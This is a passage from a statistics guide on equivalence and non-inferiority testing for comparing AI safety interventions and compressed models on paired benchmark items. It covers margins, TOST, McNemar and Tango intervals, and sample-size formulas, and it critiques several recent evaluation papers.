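An insensitive evaluation can also hide differences. If both models pass nearly every item on an easy benchmark, they will look alike whatever their weaknesses. Grading errors have a similar effect. If a grader mislabels a random 10% of answers, a true difference of 5 pp shrinks to 4 pp on average. Such faults make it harder to show a difference in an ordinary comparison, but easier to show equivalence in an equivalence test. The FDA calls the ability to detect a difference of a given size "assay sensitivity."

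Drug trials often leave out the placebo because it would be unethical to deny patients an effective treatment, but running an unprotected model on a benchmark harms nobody. EMA considers a trial with three groups (new treatment, old treatment and placebo) scientifically ideal. An AI developer can do the equivalent by scoring A, B and the model with no intervention on the same items, which shows whether A still works and whether the benchmark can detect that it does. The developer should fix the fraction to be kept in advance, then calculate M1 from the new data. Outside researchers may be unable to do this if they can't switch the intervention off. EMA advises using a stricter margin when constancy is doubtful.

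### Losses that add up across replacements

A developer that regularly replaces its safeguards may compare each new one only with the one it replaces. Small losses can then accumulate even if every comparison stays within the equivalence margin, a problem medical statisticians call biocreep.

In the example, the failure rate is 20% with no intervention and 8% with A. Three replacements in a row, each just inside the 4.3 pp margin, would raise it from 8% to 12.3%, 16.7% and then 21%, which is worse than no intervention. This is unlikely, because a replacement that loses almost the full margin has only about a 5% chance of passing each test. Smaller losses are much more likely to pass. With a margin of 2 pp, 5,000 items and 12% discordance, a replacement that is truly 1 pp worse would pass a non-inferiority test about two times in three. Six such replacements in a row would raise the failure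 rate by 6 pp, which is half of A's 12 pp improvement.

If some replacements were better and others worse, the changes would partly cancel. Safety is more likely to decline steadily when the developer chooses each replacement for another reason, such as cost or speed, and checks only that it is not much less safe than the last one.

Recalculating M2 at each step does not solve the problem. If each replacement keeps half of its predecessor's gain, three replacements reduce the gain from 12 pp to 1.5 pp. A better rule is to keep A as a fixed reference and require every successor to stay within the same margin of it. This means rerunning A on each new base model, since its old scores may no longer be comparable.

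### Absolute, relative and standardised margins

A margin can be an absolute difference (2 percentage points), a ratio of failure rates (no more than 1.25 times as many failures) or a number of standard deviations. These can allow the same difference at one failure rate and very different ones at others. The table shows the highest failure rate B could have under each margin.

| A's failure rate | Absolute margin of 2 pp | Ratio of 1.25 | 0.075 standard deviations |
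|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 50% | 43.7% |
| 8% | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.25% | 1.7% |

An absolute margin translates directly into a number of harmful outputs, which deployment decisions usually depend on. But at a failure rate of 1%, a margin of 2 percentage points would allow failures to triple. A ratio may be better for benchmarks of very different difficulty, since the FDA notes that relative measures may be more stable when background rates differ between studies. Researchers who use a ratio have to state whether it compares failure rates or pass rates, because a rise in failures from 8% to 10% is a 25% increase in the failure rate but only a 2.2% fall in the pass rate.

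Standardised margins, expressed in standard deviations, allow comparisons between scales that have no common unit, such as scores from different graders. However, the standard deviation may itself change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied the effect of replacing a language model that grades research proposals with a newer version. On the same 48 proposals, the typical scores had a standard deviation of 0.94 points under one version of Mistral-Small and 0.31 under the next, because the newer version gave nearly every proposal the same score. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations would therefore be 0.19 points under the older version and 0.06 under the newer one. For pass-or-fail items, margins in percentage points or ratios are easier to defend.

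### Symmetric margins and margins for each benchmark

A symmetric margin on an absolute scale might run from −2 to +2 percentage points. On a ratio scale, the lower limit is the inverse of the upper one, so an upper limit of 1.25 is paired with a lower limit of 0.80. A one-sided margin, used when deciding whether to replace one intervention with another, keeps only the limit on the harmful side.

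A margin suitable for non-inferiority is often too wide for a claim of equivalence. The FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely justifies calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar", and it expects an equivalence margin to be smaller than M2. Showing that B keeps half of A's gain therefore doesn't justify saying that B performs on par with A.

The developer must also choose between one margin for all ten benchmarks and a separate margin for each. A single margin is simple and leaves little room for adjustment, but it treats a 1 pp loss on insults the same as a 1 pp loss on help with cyberattacks. Separate margins can reflect severity and volume. If users make 1,000 requests a day for insults and the developer would accept 20 more failures, the margin is 2 pp. If they make 200 requests for help with cyberattacks and the developer would accept only one more failure, the margin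 is 0.5 pp. But ten margins give a researcher ten chances to choose a convenient number. Two or three severity classes, each with its own margin and a written reason for it, are probably a reasonable compromise.

Any margin on an average also needs a limit on the loss on each benchmark. In the earlier example, B trailed by 20 pp on one benchmark, but its average deficit was still within a 2 pp margin.

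### Margins chosen after the results

A researcher who has already seen the interval can nearly always find a margin that contains it. EMA strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence the choice. Even before seeing any data, a researcher who knows that 500 items are too few for a 2 pp margin may be tempted to choose 5 pp simply because the evaluation can meet it. EMA calls this an "arbitrary achievable margin" and says companies should instead acknowledge that a trial of feasible size cannot support the claim.

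*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much the result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin. Ternovtsii and Bilak 
compared five designs for language models that send each piece of text to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The designs differed in how they chose the experts. They measured quality by average loss in predicting text, where lower is better, and tested all ten pairs of designs for equivalence.

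| Margin (difference in loss) | Pairs found equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 of 10 |

Of the three margins, 0.03 is the smallest at which every pair passes, and the headline claim that all five designs are equivalent uses it. Ternovtsii and Bilak deserve credit for also reporting the stricter result. However, they justify the 0.03 margin with two quantities from the same study: the difference between two training runs of one design (0.013) and the advantage of a different kind of router (0.033). Neither shows that a difference of 0.03 is too small to matter to anyone using the models.

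The result is also fragile. For the two designs furthest apart, the 90% interval runs from −0.030 to −0.017, which passes only because the study counts an interval that touches the margin as equivalent. An alternative analysis that allows for correlation between neighbouring batches of text gives −0.031 to −0.019, which extends past the margin, but the paper still lists the pair as equivalent.

Ternovtsii and Bilak use the other router to check that their test could detect a real difference. They describe its advantage as clearly outside the equivalence band, but the 90% interval for that advantage runs from 0.025 to 0.041. The interval excludes zero but includes values below the 0.03 margin, so the check shows that there is a difference but not that it is larger than the margin.

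The choice of measure also mattered. When they compared three of the designs on three question-answering benchmarks with a margin of 2 percentage points, only one of the nine comparisons passed the equivalence test. All the models scored close to chance on these benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence about the designs, but it does mean that the claim of equivalence should be limited to predicting text.

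Zhang and Yang are more careful about margins set after seeing the data. For each result where they found no clear effect, they calculated the smallest margin that would contain the 90% interval. They call these margins exclusion bounds, not evidence of equivalence, because they derived them from the data instead of deciding beforehand what effect size would matter. For example, giving both versions of a grader the same background facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.060 standard deviations, and the data excluded changes of 0.143 or more. In another experiment, with 33 proposals, the bound was 0.427. They say a result this imprecise should be read as inconclusive.

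The developer can report the inconclusive 500-item benchmark in the same way. Its 90% interval for B's lead runs from −0.5 to +4.5 pp, so the data exclude a difference of more than 4.5 pp in either direction. This statement is accurate, and readers who already have a margin in mind can use it. Calling the interventions "equivalent within 4.5 pp", however, would imply that someone had decided a 4.5 pp difference did not matter.

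## Testing equivalence on one benchmark

### The paired table

Both of the developer's models answered the same 500 items, so every item falls into one of four cells.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 275 | 25 (b) | 300 |
| **A fails** | 35 (c) | 165 | 200 |
| **Total** | 310 | 190 | 500 |

A's model alone passes b of the n items, and B's model alone passes c. The 275 items that both pass cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so A's lead is (b − c)/n and B's lead is (c − b)/n = 10/500, or 2.0 pp.

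To find the standard error, give each item a score of +1 if only B's model passes, −1 if only A's passes and 0 if they agree. The average of these scores is B's lead. Their squares are 1 for every disagreement and 0 otherwise, so the average square is the discordance rate. The variance of a set of numbers is its average square minus its squared average:

(b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)² = 0.12 − 0.0004 = 0.1196

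The standard error of the lead is √(0.1196/500) = 0.0155, or 1.55 pp. Because the squared lead is so small, the standard error depends almost entirely on the number of items and how often the models disagree.

### Why pairing matters

Many papers report only the two pass rates, and a reader who has nothing else must treat them as independent. The variances then add:

(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38)/500 = 0.00095

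This gives a standard error of 3.08 pp, twice the paired figure. Matching the paired precision would take about four times as many items.

Pairing helps because the same items tend to be hard for both models. If the two sets of results were unrelated, models with these pass rates would disagree on about 238 of the 500 items, but they disagree on only 60. The independent formula counts variation in item difficulty as noise in both scores, though most of it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

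*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, may have lost this advantage in its equivalence tests. It used a paired test to compare two scoring criteria on the same 2,250 dialogues and explained that a test for independent samples would be inappropriate. But its equivalence tests between experimental conditions used the formula for independent proportions. Each condition had 530 dialogues, from five models and 106 scenarios. One observed difference of 0.6 pp had a 90% interval from −3.6 to +4.7 pp, and only three of the 15 comparisons showed equivalence within a margin of 5 pp. If the conditions shared the same scenarios, as the counts suggest, a paired analysis would probably have given narrower intervals.

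Pairing also requires records that identify each item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in language models, kept the results of 5,000 problems in each condition but did not link them across conditions. Its equivalence test therefore used three run averages, although the paper notes that a paired test would have needed no further model calls. In public records of compressed models, Singh found cases where the two versions had not answered the same questions. He included an item in his analysis only if the full prompt text was identical for both models.

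### McNemar's test for a difference

McNemar's test is the coin-tossing test already applied to the 60 disagreements. Its exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × P(X ≤ the smaller of b and c),

where X is the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, and any result above 1 counts as 1. For 25 and 35, p is 0.245.

The exact test is conservative, meaning that its false positive rate is below the nominal level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test would find a difference that did not exist, across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For the developer's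 benchmark, it gives p = 0.200. A conservative test reduces false claims of a difference, but it also produces more non-significant results that people can misread as evidence that the interventions perform alike.

McNemar's test uses only the items on which the models disagree. A split of 35 to 25 gives the same p-value whether the benchmark has 60 items or 60,000, although B's lead would be 17 pp in the first case and 0.02 pp in the second. An equivalence test also has to use the items on which the models agree.

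Speculative decoding saves time by having a small model draft text that a larger one checks. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether it changes the larger model's scores on safety and general-knowledge questions. For three pairs of models using one version of the technique, the scores with and without drafting differed on only two to four of 953 prompts, and McNemar's test gave p-values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625. Those p-values are almost no evidence that the scores are alike, because four or fewer disagreements cannot give a significant result, however they split. The evidence comes from the roughly 950 prompts on which the scores agreed. The pair with a p-value of 0.5 must have had two disagreements, both in the same direction, and its 90% interval extends to a difference of only about 0.6 percentage points.

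### TOST step by step

The developer has declared a margin of 2 pp. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Calculate B's lead (2.0 pp) and its standard error (1.55 pp).
2. Test the null hypothesis that B's true lead is −2 pp or lower. The observed lead is 4.0 pp above that limit, or 2.6 standard errors, so p = 0.005. The data reject this hypothesis.
3. Test the null hypothesis that B's true lead is +2 pp or higher. The observed lead is exactly at that limit, so p = 0.50. The data do not reject this hypothesis.
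4. Report the larger p-value, 0.50, because equivalence requires both tests to succeed. The benchmark does not establish equivalence.

At this discordance rate, the models would have failed the equivalence test even with equal scores, because the 90% interval would have extended 2.55 pp either side of zero (p = 0.098). With 500 items, they can pass at a margin of 2 pp only if they disagree on 36 items or fewer.

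A researcher can often see this problem before running the equivalence test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of language models on the American law school admission test, applied TOST with a 2 pp margin to a set of 1,037 questions. It did not apply TOST to an official 77-question exam, because the smallest margin that exam could have supported was above 2 pp.

### Why the interval is 90%

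Each one-sided test at the 5% level requires the observed lead to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside its limit. Both tests therefore succeed exactly when the 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the lead, fits within the margin. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* gives the general rule that tests at level α correspond to a 100(1 − 2α)% interval.

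The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%, even with two tests. B's true lead cannot be both below −2 pp and above +2 pp, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. The developer would have to reject that one to declare equivalence wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time. A 95% interval would lower this limit to 2.5% but make equivalence harder to show.

An ordinary two-sided test for a difference at the 5% level still uses the 95% interval, and using the 90% interval instead can change the result. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), people rated the output of two models on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229 points, inside the margin of 0.25. The corresponding 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to +0.25, which includes zero, so a conventional two-sided test would not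 find a difference. Using the 90% interval for that test would suggest that the models are both different and equivalent, because that interval excludes zero.

### When the normal interval is unsafe

The calculations above use the normal approximation, which works well with 60 disagreements but badly with very few. If the models never disagree, the estimated standard error and the width of the interval are both zero. In Kadadekar's study, 25 of 27 equivalence tests passed at a margin of 3 pp, and the other two failed for this technical reason, since both models had identical scores at the ceiling. Kadadekar sensibly flagged these cases separately instead of counting them as failures, but a better interval would have avoided the problem.

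Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, provides one. The normal method estimates the standard error from the observed results. Tango's score test instead estimates what it would be if the true difference were exactly at the limit being tested. To test whether B is worse than A by less than m, it calculates

Z = (c − b + nm) / √(n(2q − m(m + 1))),

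where q is the best estimate of the share of items that only A's model passes, assuming that B is worse by exactly m. A quadratic equation gives q, so the calculation needs no special software. With m = 0 the formula becomes McNemar's test. The confidence interval consists of all the differences that the test does not reject.

When two models never disagree, Tango's 90% interval extends 2.71/(n + 2.71) on each side of zero. For the 77 items in the official law school test, that is 3.4 pp, so the test could not have established equivalence within 2 pp even if the models had agreed on every question. Establishing equivalence within 2 pp requires at least 133 items.

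An easier correction is to add 1 to both b and c and 2 to n before using the normal formula. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel, 2016) describes this correction alongside Tango's. The table compares the three methods on a benchmark of 500 items.

| Only A passes | Only B passes | Normal 90% interval | After adding 1 to b and c | Tango |
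|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35 | −0.5 to +4.5 pp | −0.6 to +4.6 pp | −0.6 to +4.6 pp |
| 0 | 5 | +0.27 to +1.73 pp | +0.13 to +1.86 pp | +0.46 to +2.04 pp |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −0.5 to +0.5 pp | −0.5 to +0.5 pp |

In the second row, the result at a 2 pp margin depends on the method. Equivalence passes easily with the normal interval (p = 0.012) but just fails with Tango's (p = 0.055). Tango's result is more accurate. If B's true lead were 2 pp and every disagreement favoured B, the developer would expect ten disagreements and would see five or fewer 6.5% of the time.

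In Tango's simulations with 30 pairs and a true difference exactly at a margin of 10 points, two earlier normal-type tests wrongly declared the treatments equivalent in up to 18.7% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. The error rate of his test stayed between 3.6% and 5.3% across the sample sizes he tried.

"Exact" intervals are not always safer. The usual method calculates an exact interval for the share of disagreements that favour B, then multiplies by the observed discordance rate as if that rate were known. If all five disagreements favour B, the upper limit for the share is 100%, so the interval excludes any true lead larger than the observed 1 pp. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, criticized this method for producing intervals that are effectively one-sided. The exact calculation is reliable for McNemar's test, but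 Tango's interval is a better default for equivalence when disagreements are few.

The bootstrap is another alternative. It draws 500 items at random from the original 500, with replacement, keeping each item's two results together, and recalculates the lead. After thousands of repeats, the middle 90% of the leads forms the interval. When the two results differ on many items, this interval is close to the one from the normal formula. On the 2,250 dialogues in *MisconceptDialogue*, the bootstrap gave a 95% interval of 36.6 to 41.8 pp for the gap between scoring criteria, and the normal formula gives 36.9 to 41.5 pp.

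The bootstrap is most useful when items come in groups, such as ten rewordings of one harmful request, because the researcher can draw whole groups at a time. It doesn't help when the models never disagree, since every redraw gives a lead of zero.

### Graded scores

Some safety benchmarks grade each answer on a scale, for example from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The paired method still works. The estimated difference is the average, across items, of B's score minus A's, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those per-item differences divided by √n.

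Suppose B's answers score 0.04 points lower on average over 500 items, and the per-item differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√500 = 0.036, so the 90% interval runs from −0.10 to +0.02. This interval lies within a margin of ±0.15 points, so the two models are equivalent on this measure. With few items, the slightly larger multiplier from the t distribution should replace 1.645. A clinical trial of dental aligners, *Accuracy of final canine retraction with and without a palatal power arm*, applied this paired version of TOST to measurements of tooth movement, with margins of 0.5 mm and 1.5 degrees fixed in advance.

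Converting graded scores to pass or fail discards information. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a permutation test for graded scores. The test randomly swaps the two models' scores on each item to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Like McNemar's test, it tests for a difference, so a claim of equivalence still needs a confidence interval. The bootstrap is a good way to compute one if the differences are very uneven, as when most are zero and a few are extreme.

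### A loss that is both real and small

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon wanted to detect when changes that make a language model cheaper to run also make it worse. They compared modified versions of several models with the originals on six benchmarks, using the paired table and a one-sided exact McNemar test. The comparison for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, used 25,282 items in all.

The first four changes tested should have made no difference: repeating the same command, using different software, running on one processor instead of eight, and using a different type of processor. The models ran at temperature zero, which should make them give the same answer every time. Even so, between 1.3% and 2.8% of items changed from pass to fail or the reverse, because tiny rounding errors can alter an answer. When the same command was repeated, all but three of the 331 changes in result were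 on one mathematics benchmark, with almost equal numbers in each direction.

Kübler and colleagues then tested compressed versions, but did not test for equivalence. The table shows the repeat and three of these versions, with 90% intervals and equivalence verdicts at a 2 pp margin calculated from the published counts.

| Version | Only original passes | Only new version passes | Discordance | Loss | 90% interval for loss | Verdict |
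|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 pp | −0.1 to +0.1 | Equivalent only |
| FP8 (8-bit model) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 pp | −0.3 to +0.3 | Equivalent only |
| KV-FP8 (8-bit attention and its stored values) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 pp | 0.5 to 1.1 | Different and equivalent |
| w4a16 (4-bit weights) | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 pp | 1.4 to 2.1 | Different only |

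The KV-FP8 version lost 0.79 pp with a standard error of 0.19 pp. The loss is statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.00002), but the interval lies well inside a margin of 2 pp, though not inside a margin of 1 pp. Treating the two scores as independent would have more than doubled the standard error, to 0.44 pp, and the loss would not have been significant in a two-sided test (p = 0.07).

These figures pool six benchmarks, which raises questions about how to combine them, but the largest benchmark alone supports the same conclusion. On the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, the original passed 479 items that the KV-FP8 version failed, and the KV-FP8 version passed 393 that the original failed. The KV-FP8 version's accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 1.1 points.

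Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing items on which the models are unlikely to disagree, because these take compute to run but don't help detect a loss. In one trial they cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 items to 6,807 and still kept 1,662 of the 1,864 disagreements between the original and the KV-FP8 version. This is good advice for finding a difference, but in an equivalence test the developer also has to rescale the margin, because the same surplus of failures is a larger percentage of a shorter benchmark. Here, a margin of 2 pp on the full benchmark corresponds to about 3.5 pp on the reduced one.

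### Equal scores do not mean equal behaviour

The FP8 and KV-FP8 versions disagreed with the original on almost the same share of items, but only KV-FP8 scored measurably lower. This can happen because disagreements in opposite directions cancel in the score but still count toward the discordance rate.

Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals shows how common this cancellation is. The median discordance rate was 12%, while the median change in score was 2.2 pp. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models differed on individual items. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, each model passed 34 that the other failed. McNemar's test gives p = 1 for this result, but the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy extends almost 7 pp either side of zero, so the result doesn't show that the models are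 equally accurate, let alone that they behave alike.

These figures come from compressed models, not safety interventions, and they vary with the source. The median discordance was 13.7% among older models compressed by volunteers and 4.8% among newer ones released by a single vendor. Two safety interventions might well disagree more than either group of compressed models did, because each is meant to change the model's behaviour and they may change it in different ways, but we can't tell from Singh's data whether they do.

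Pass-or-fail scores also hide some differences between models. When Singh compared two compression methods on mathematics problems, one model was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of them, but the models' answers differed on 28.7%, because sometimes both gave wrong answers, but not the same one. Similarly, two safety-trained models could both fail an item, one by giving a vague hint and the other by giving full instructions.

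Statisticians who compare medical treatments distinguish average equivalence from individual equivalence, which means that each patient could switch treatments and get much the same result. TOST on pass rates tests only average equivalence. If the 25 items that only A's model passes are mostly about weapons and the 35 that only B's passes are mostly about insults, replacing A with B could be a mistake even though B scores higher. The developer should read all 60 items on which the models differ, which takes an afternoon at most.

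Some of those disagreements will be noise. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) retested two models, Opus 5 and Gemini. Their overall rates stayed within the original confidence intervals, but on one set of 18 items, only 11 of Opus 5's verdicts and 15 of Gemini's matched those from the first test. Running A's model twice on the same 500 items would give the developer a baseline. If the two runs differ on 10% of items, a 12% disagreement with B is weak evidence that the interventions lead to different behaviour. If they differ on only 1%, most of the 60 disagreements with B probably reflect real differences between the models.

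## Working out how many items are needed

The developer could have calculated beforehand that 500 items were too few for a 2 pp margin. The calculation requires only the margin, the desired power and an estimate of how often the models will disagree.

### The power of an equivalence test

With n items and a discordance rate of p_d, the standard error (SE) of B's lead is about √(p_d/n). To pass the equivalence test with margin m, the observed lead must be within m − 1.645 × SE of zero.

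If the two models truly have the same pass rate, the observed lead varies around zero in a roughly normal distribution. The probability that it falls inside that range is

power = 2Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If m is smaller than 1.645 SE, no observed lead can pass and the power is zero.

The test can fail because the observed lead is too high or too low. For 80% power, each kind of failure can have a probability of 10%, so Φ must equal 0.9. That happens at 1.282, which gives

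n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × p_d / m² = 8.56 × p_d / m².

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) derives the same two formulas for counting training runs instead of items. The item counts below are for the developer's discordance rate of 12%.

| Margin | Items for 80% power | Power with 500 items | Power with 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
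| 1 pp | 10,280 | 0% | 31% |
| 2 pp | 2,570 | 0% | 99% |
| 3 pp | 1,140 | 23% | over 99% |
| 5 pp | 410 | 89% | over 99% |

The required number of items is proportional to the discordance rate, so a 6% rate requires half as many items as a 12% rate. At 12% discordance and a margin of 2 percentage points, an evaluation with fewer than about 810 items has practically no chance of passing. These counts are for a single test, and a developer who wants to establish equivalence on all ten benchmarks at once needs more items on each.

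### When the models are not exactly equal

Two different training methods will rarely produce exactly the same pass rate. If B's true lead is 1 pp and the margin is 2 pp, the nearer limit is only 1 pp away. Nearly all failures then occur at that limit, so the full 20% chance of failure can fall there and 0.842 replaces 1.282:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d / (m − |d|)² = 6.18 × 0.12 / 0.01² ≈ 7,400.

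| True difference | Items for 80% power at a 2 pp margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 |
| 0.5 pp | 3,350 |
| 1.0 pp | 7,400 |
| 1.5 pp | 29,700 |
| 2.0 pp | No number is enough |

At a true difference of 2 pp, the test passes at most 5% of the time, however many items the developer uses. Assuming a true difference of zero therefore gives the minimum number of items. Unless the developer has good reason to expect the models to be almost identical, they should plan for a small difference, such as 0.5 pp.

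The developer can reduce the number of items far more with a one-sided test, if the decision only requires showing that B is not much worse than A. If B is truly 1 pp better, showing that it is no more than 2 pp worse than A takes about 820 items, compared with 7,400 for two-sided equivalence.

### Detecting a difference takes about as many items

An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level requires the observed difference to be at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. The number of items that gives it 80% power to find a true difference of δ is

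n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × p_d / δ² = 7.85 × p_d / δ².

The next table compares this with the other two aims, at 12% discordance.

| Aim, with 80% power | Multiplier | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Show non-inferiority within 2 pp when the models are equal | 6.18 | 1,855 |
| Detect a true difference of 2 pp | 7.85 | 2,355 |
| Show equivalence within 2 pp when the models are equal | 8.56 | 2,570 |

Establishing equivalence within 2 percentage points therefore takes about 9% more items than detecting a difference of 2 percentage points, so an evaluation too small for one is usually too small for the other.

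If the number of items is fixed, the developer can solve the same formula for δ to get the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the evaluation would detect with the stated power. At 12% discordance, it is 4.3 pp for 500 items and 1.4 pp for 5,000. The evaluation would detect smaller differences less often. With 500 items, it would detect a true difference of 2.2 pp, half the minimum detectable effect, about 29% of the time.

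The minimum detectable effect depends on the pair of models as well as the benchmark, because some pairs disagree more often than others. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, found that adding evidence to the model's input changed whether its answer was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. Changing which video frames the model saw altered more results. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from the added evidence was therefore more informative than a 3.5-point gain from the choice of frames.

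### Singh's tables of required counts

Singh published tables of the number of items an equivalence test needs on eleven families of benchmarks. The numbers are based on how often compressed language models disagreed with their originals, so they are only a rough guide for safety interventions. The table below shows nine of these families at a margin of 2 pp, leaving out two with fewer than ten comparisons. The last two columns give the counts recalculated with 1.282.

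| Benchmark | What it tests | Median discordance | Published count | Count for 80% power | Count at 75th-percentile discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Reasoning about stories | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 940 |
| BBH | Mixed hard reasoning | 4.4% | 681 | 940 | 1,290 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 4.5% | 695 | 960 | 2,130 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 1,430 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 4,250 |
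| ARC-Challenge | School science | 7.9% | 1,218 | 1,690 | 2,130 |
| WinoGrande | Resolving pronouns | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 | 4,740 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 5,550 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 | 3,620 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 4,820 |

Either way, the published tables show that the number of items needed depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items.

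The published counts appear too low. Singh's formula assumes a true difference of zero and a target power of 80%, but it uses 0.842 where the formula above has 1.282. An appendix on the method explains why the test uses 1.645 but not why it uses 0.842. With 0.842, the test has a 20% chance of failing at each end of the margin, so its actual power is 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 1.39 times as many items. The published counts would be right for a non-inferiority test, or for detecting a 2 pp loss with a one-sided test like the one Kübler and colleagues used.

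The same value probably explains Singh's statement that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more items than certifying equivalence. At 12% discordance, detection takes 2,355 items, which is more than the published figure for equivalence (1,855) but fewer than the corrected one (2,570).

The correction strengthens the paper's argument that many evaluations are too small. In its leading example, two compressed versions of a model answered 1,000 mathematics problems, and Singh calculated that showing equivalence within 2 pp would require 2,730. The corrected figure is about 3,780. Singh also checked eleven published claims of equivalence and found that one, for a compression method called GPTQ, used 1,838 items when it needed 2,010. He treated this as borderline because he had to estimate the discordance rate from similar models, and a rate at the lower quartile would have reduced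 the requirement to 1,364. After the correction, even the lower-quartile rate requires about 1,890 items, more than the 1,838 used. The other ten evaluations were still large enough.

The error does not affect the finding that 71% of the 1,707 public comparisons were inconclusive, because Singh obtained that figure by running the tests. The share was 69.2% (967 of 1,398) among older models compressed by volunteers and 77.7% (240 of 309) among newer ones from a single vendor. The newer models were better compressed, which made differences harder to detect, but most of the evaluations were still too small to establish equivalence. Even at the newer models' median discordance of 4.8%, establishing equivalence within 2 pp takes about 1,030 items, and many of the comparisons covered only one subject within a larger benchmark.

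### Several answers per item

Language models often answer the same question differently each time, and part of the disagreement between two models comes from this randomness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave a formula for detecting a difference that separates this part from the rest:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Each model answers every item K times, and the researcher averages its scores on that item. The term ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' true pass probabilities. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a single answer's score around each model's pass probability, averaged over the items. Only their contribution shrinks as K grows. With one pass-or-fail answer per item, the three terms sum to almost exactly the discordance rate, so the formula becomes the one for detection above.

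In Miller's example, a benchmark has 198 questions, ω² is 1/9, and σ_A² and σ_B² are both 1/6. Increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. However, the value of ω² is an arithmetic error. Miller assumes that the models' pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, so ω², the variance of their difference, should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. With this correction, the minimum detectable effect falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the original figures.

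The slip also affects Miller's suggestion that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Miller calculated that detecting a 3 pp difference with no randomness in the answers takes 969 questions, but with 1/12 the answer is 727. A minimum of 1,000 is still reasonable for many purposes. At 12% discordance, 1,000 questions give 80% power to detect a difference of about 3.1 pp, or to establish equivalence within about 3.2 pp if the models are equal.

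The repeat run of A's model, suggested earlier as a baseline, also shows how much extra answers would help. If the two runs differ on 10% of items, σ_A² is half of that, or 0.05. If B's model is equally variable, randomness accounts for 0.10 of the 0.12 discordance rate. Averaging ten answers per item from each model would cut that 0.10 to 0.01 and the total variance to 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. Testing equivalence within 2 pp would then need about 640 items instead of 2,570. If the two runs differ on only 1% of items, ten answers per item would reduce the number needed only to about 2,380.

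Extra answers are most useful when items are scarce. Even in the favourable case, each model would have to produce 6,400 answers instead of 2,570, so a developer who can easily write or obtain more items should do that first.

Setting a model's temperature to zero removes most of the randomness in its answers, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. It can change the model's average score and can increase the variation between questions, which repeated answers cannot reduce. In one of Miller's examples, that variation triples.

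Rewordings of one question, or several questions about one passage, provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error of a model's score about three times as large. The benchmark therefore provided only about a ninth as much information as the same number of unrelated questions would have. Similarly, ten rewordings each of 50 harmful requests could provide far less information than 500 unrelated requests.

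### Published detection limits

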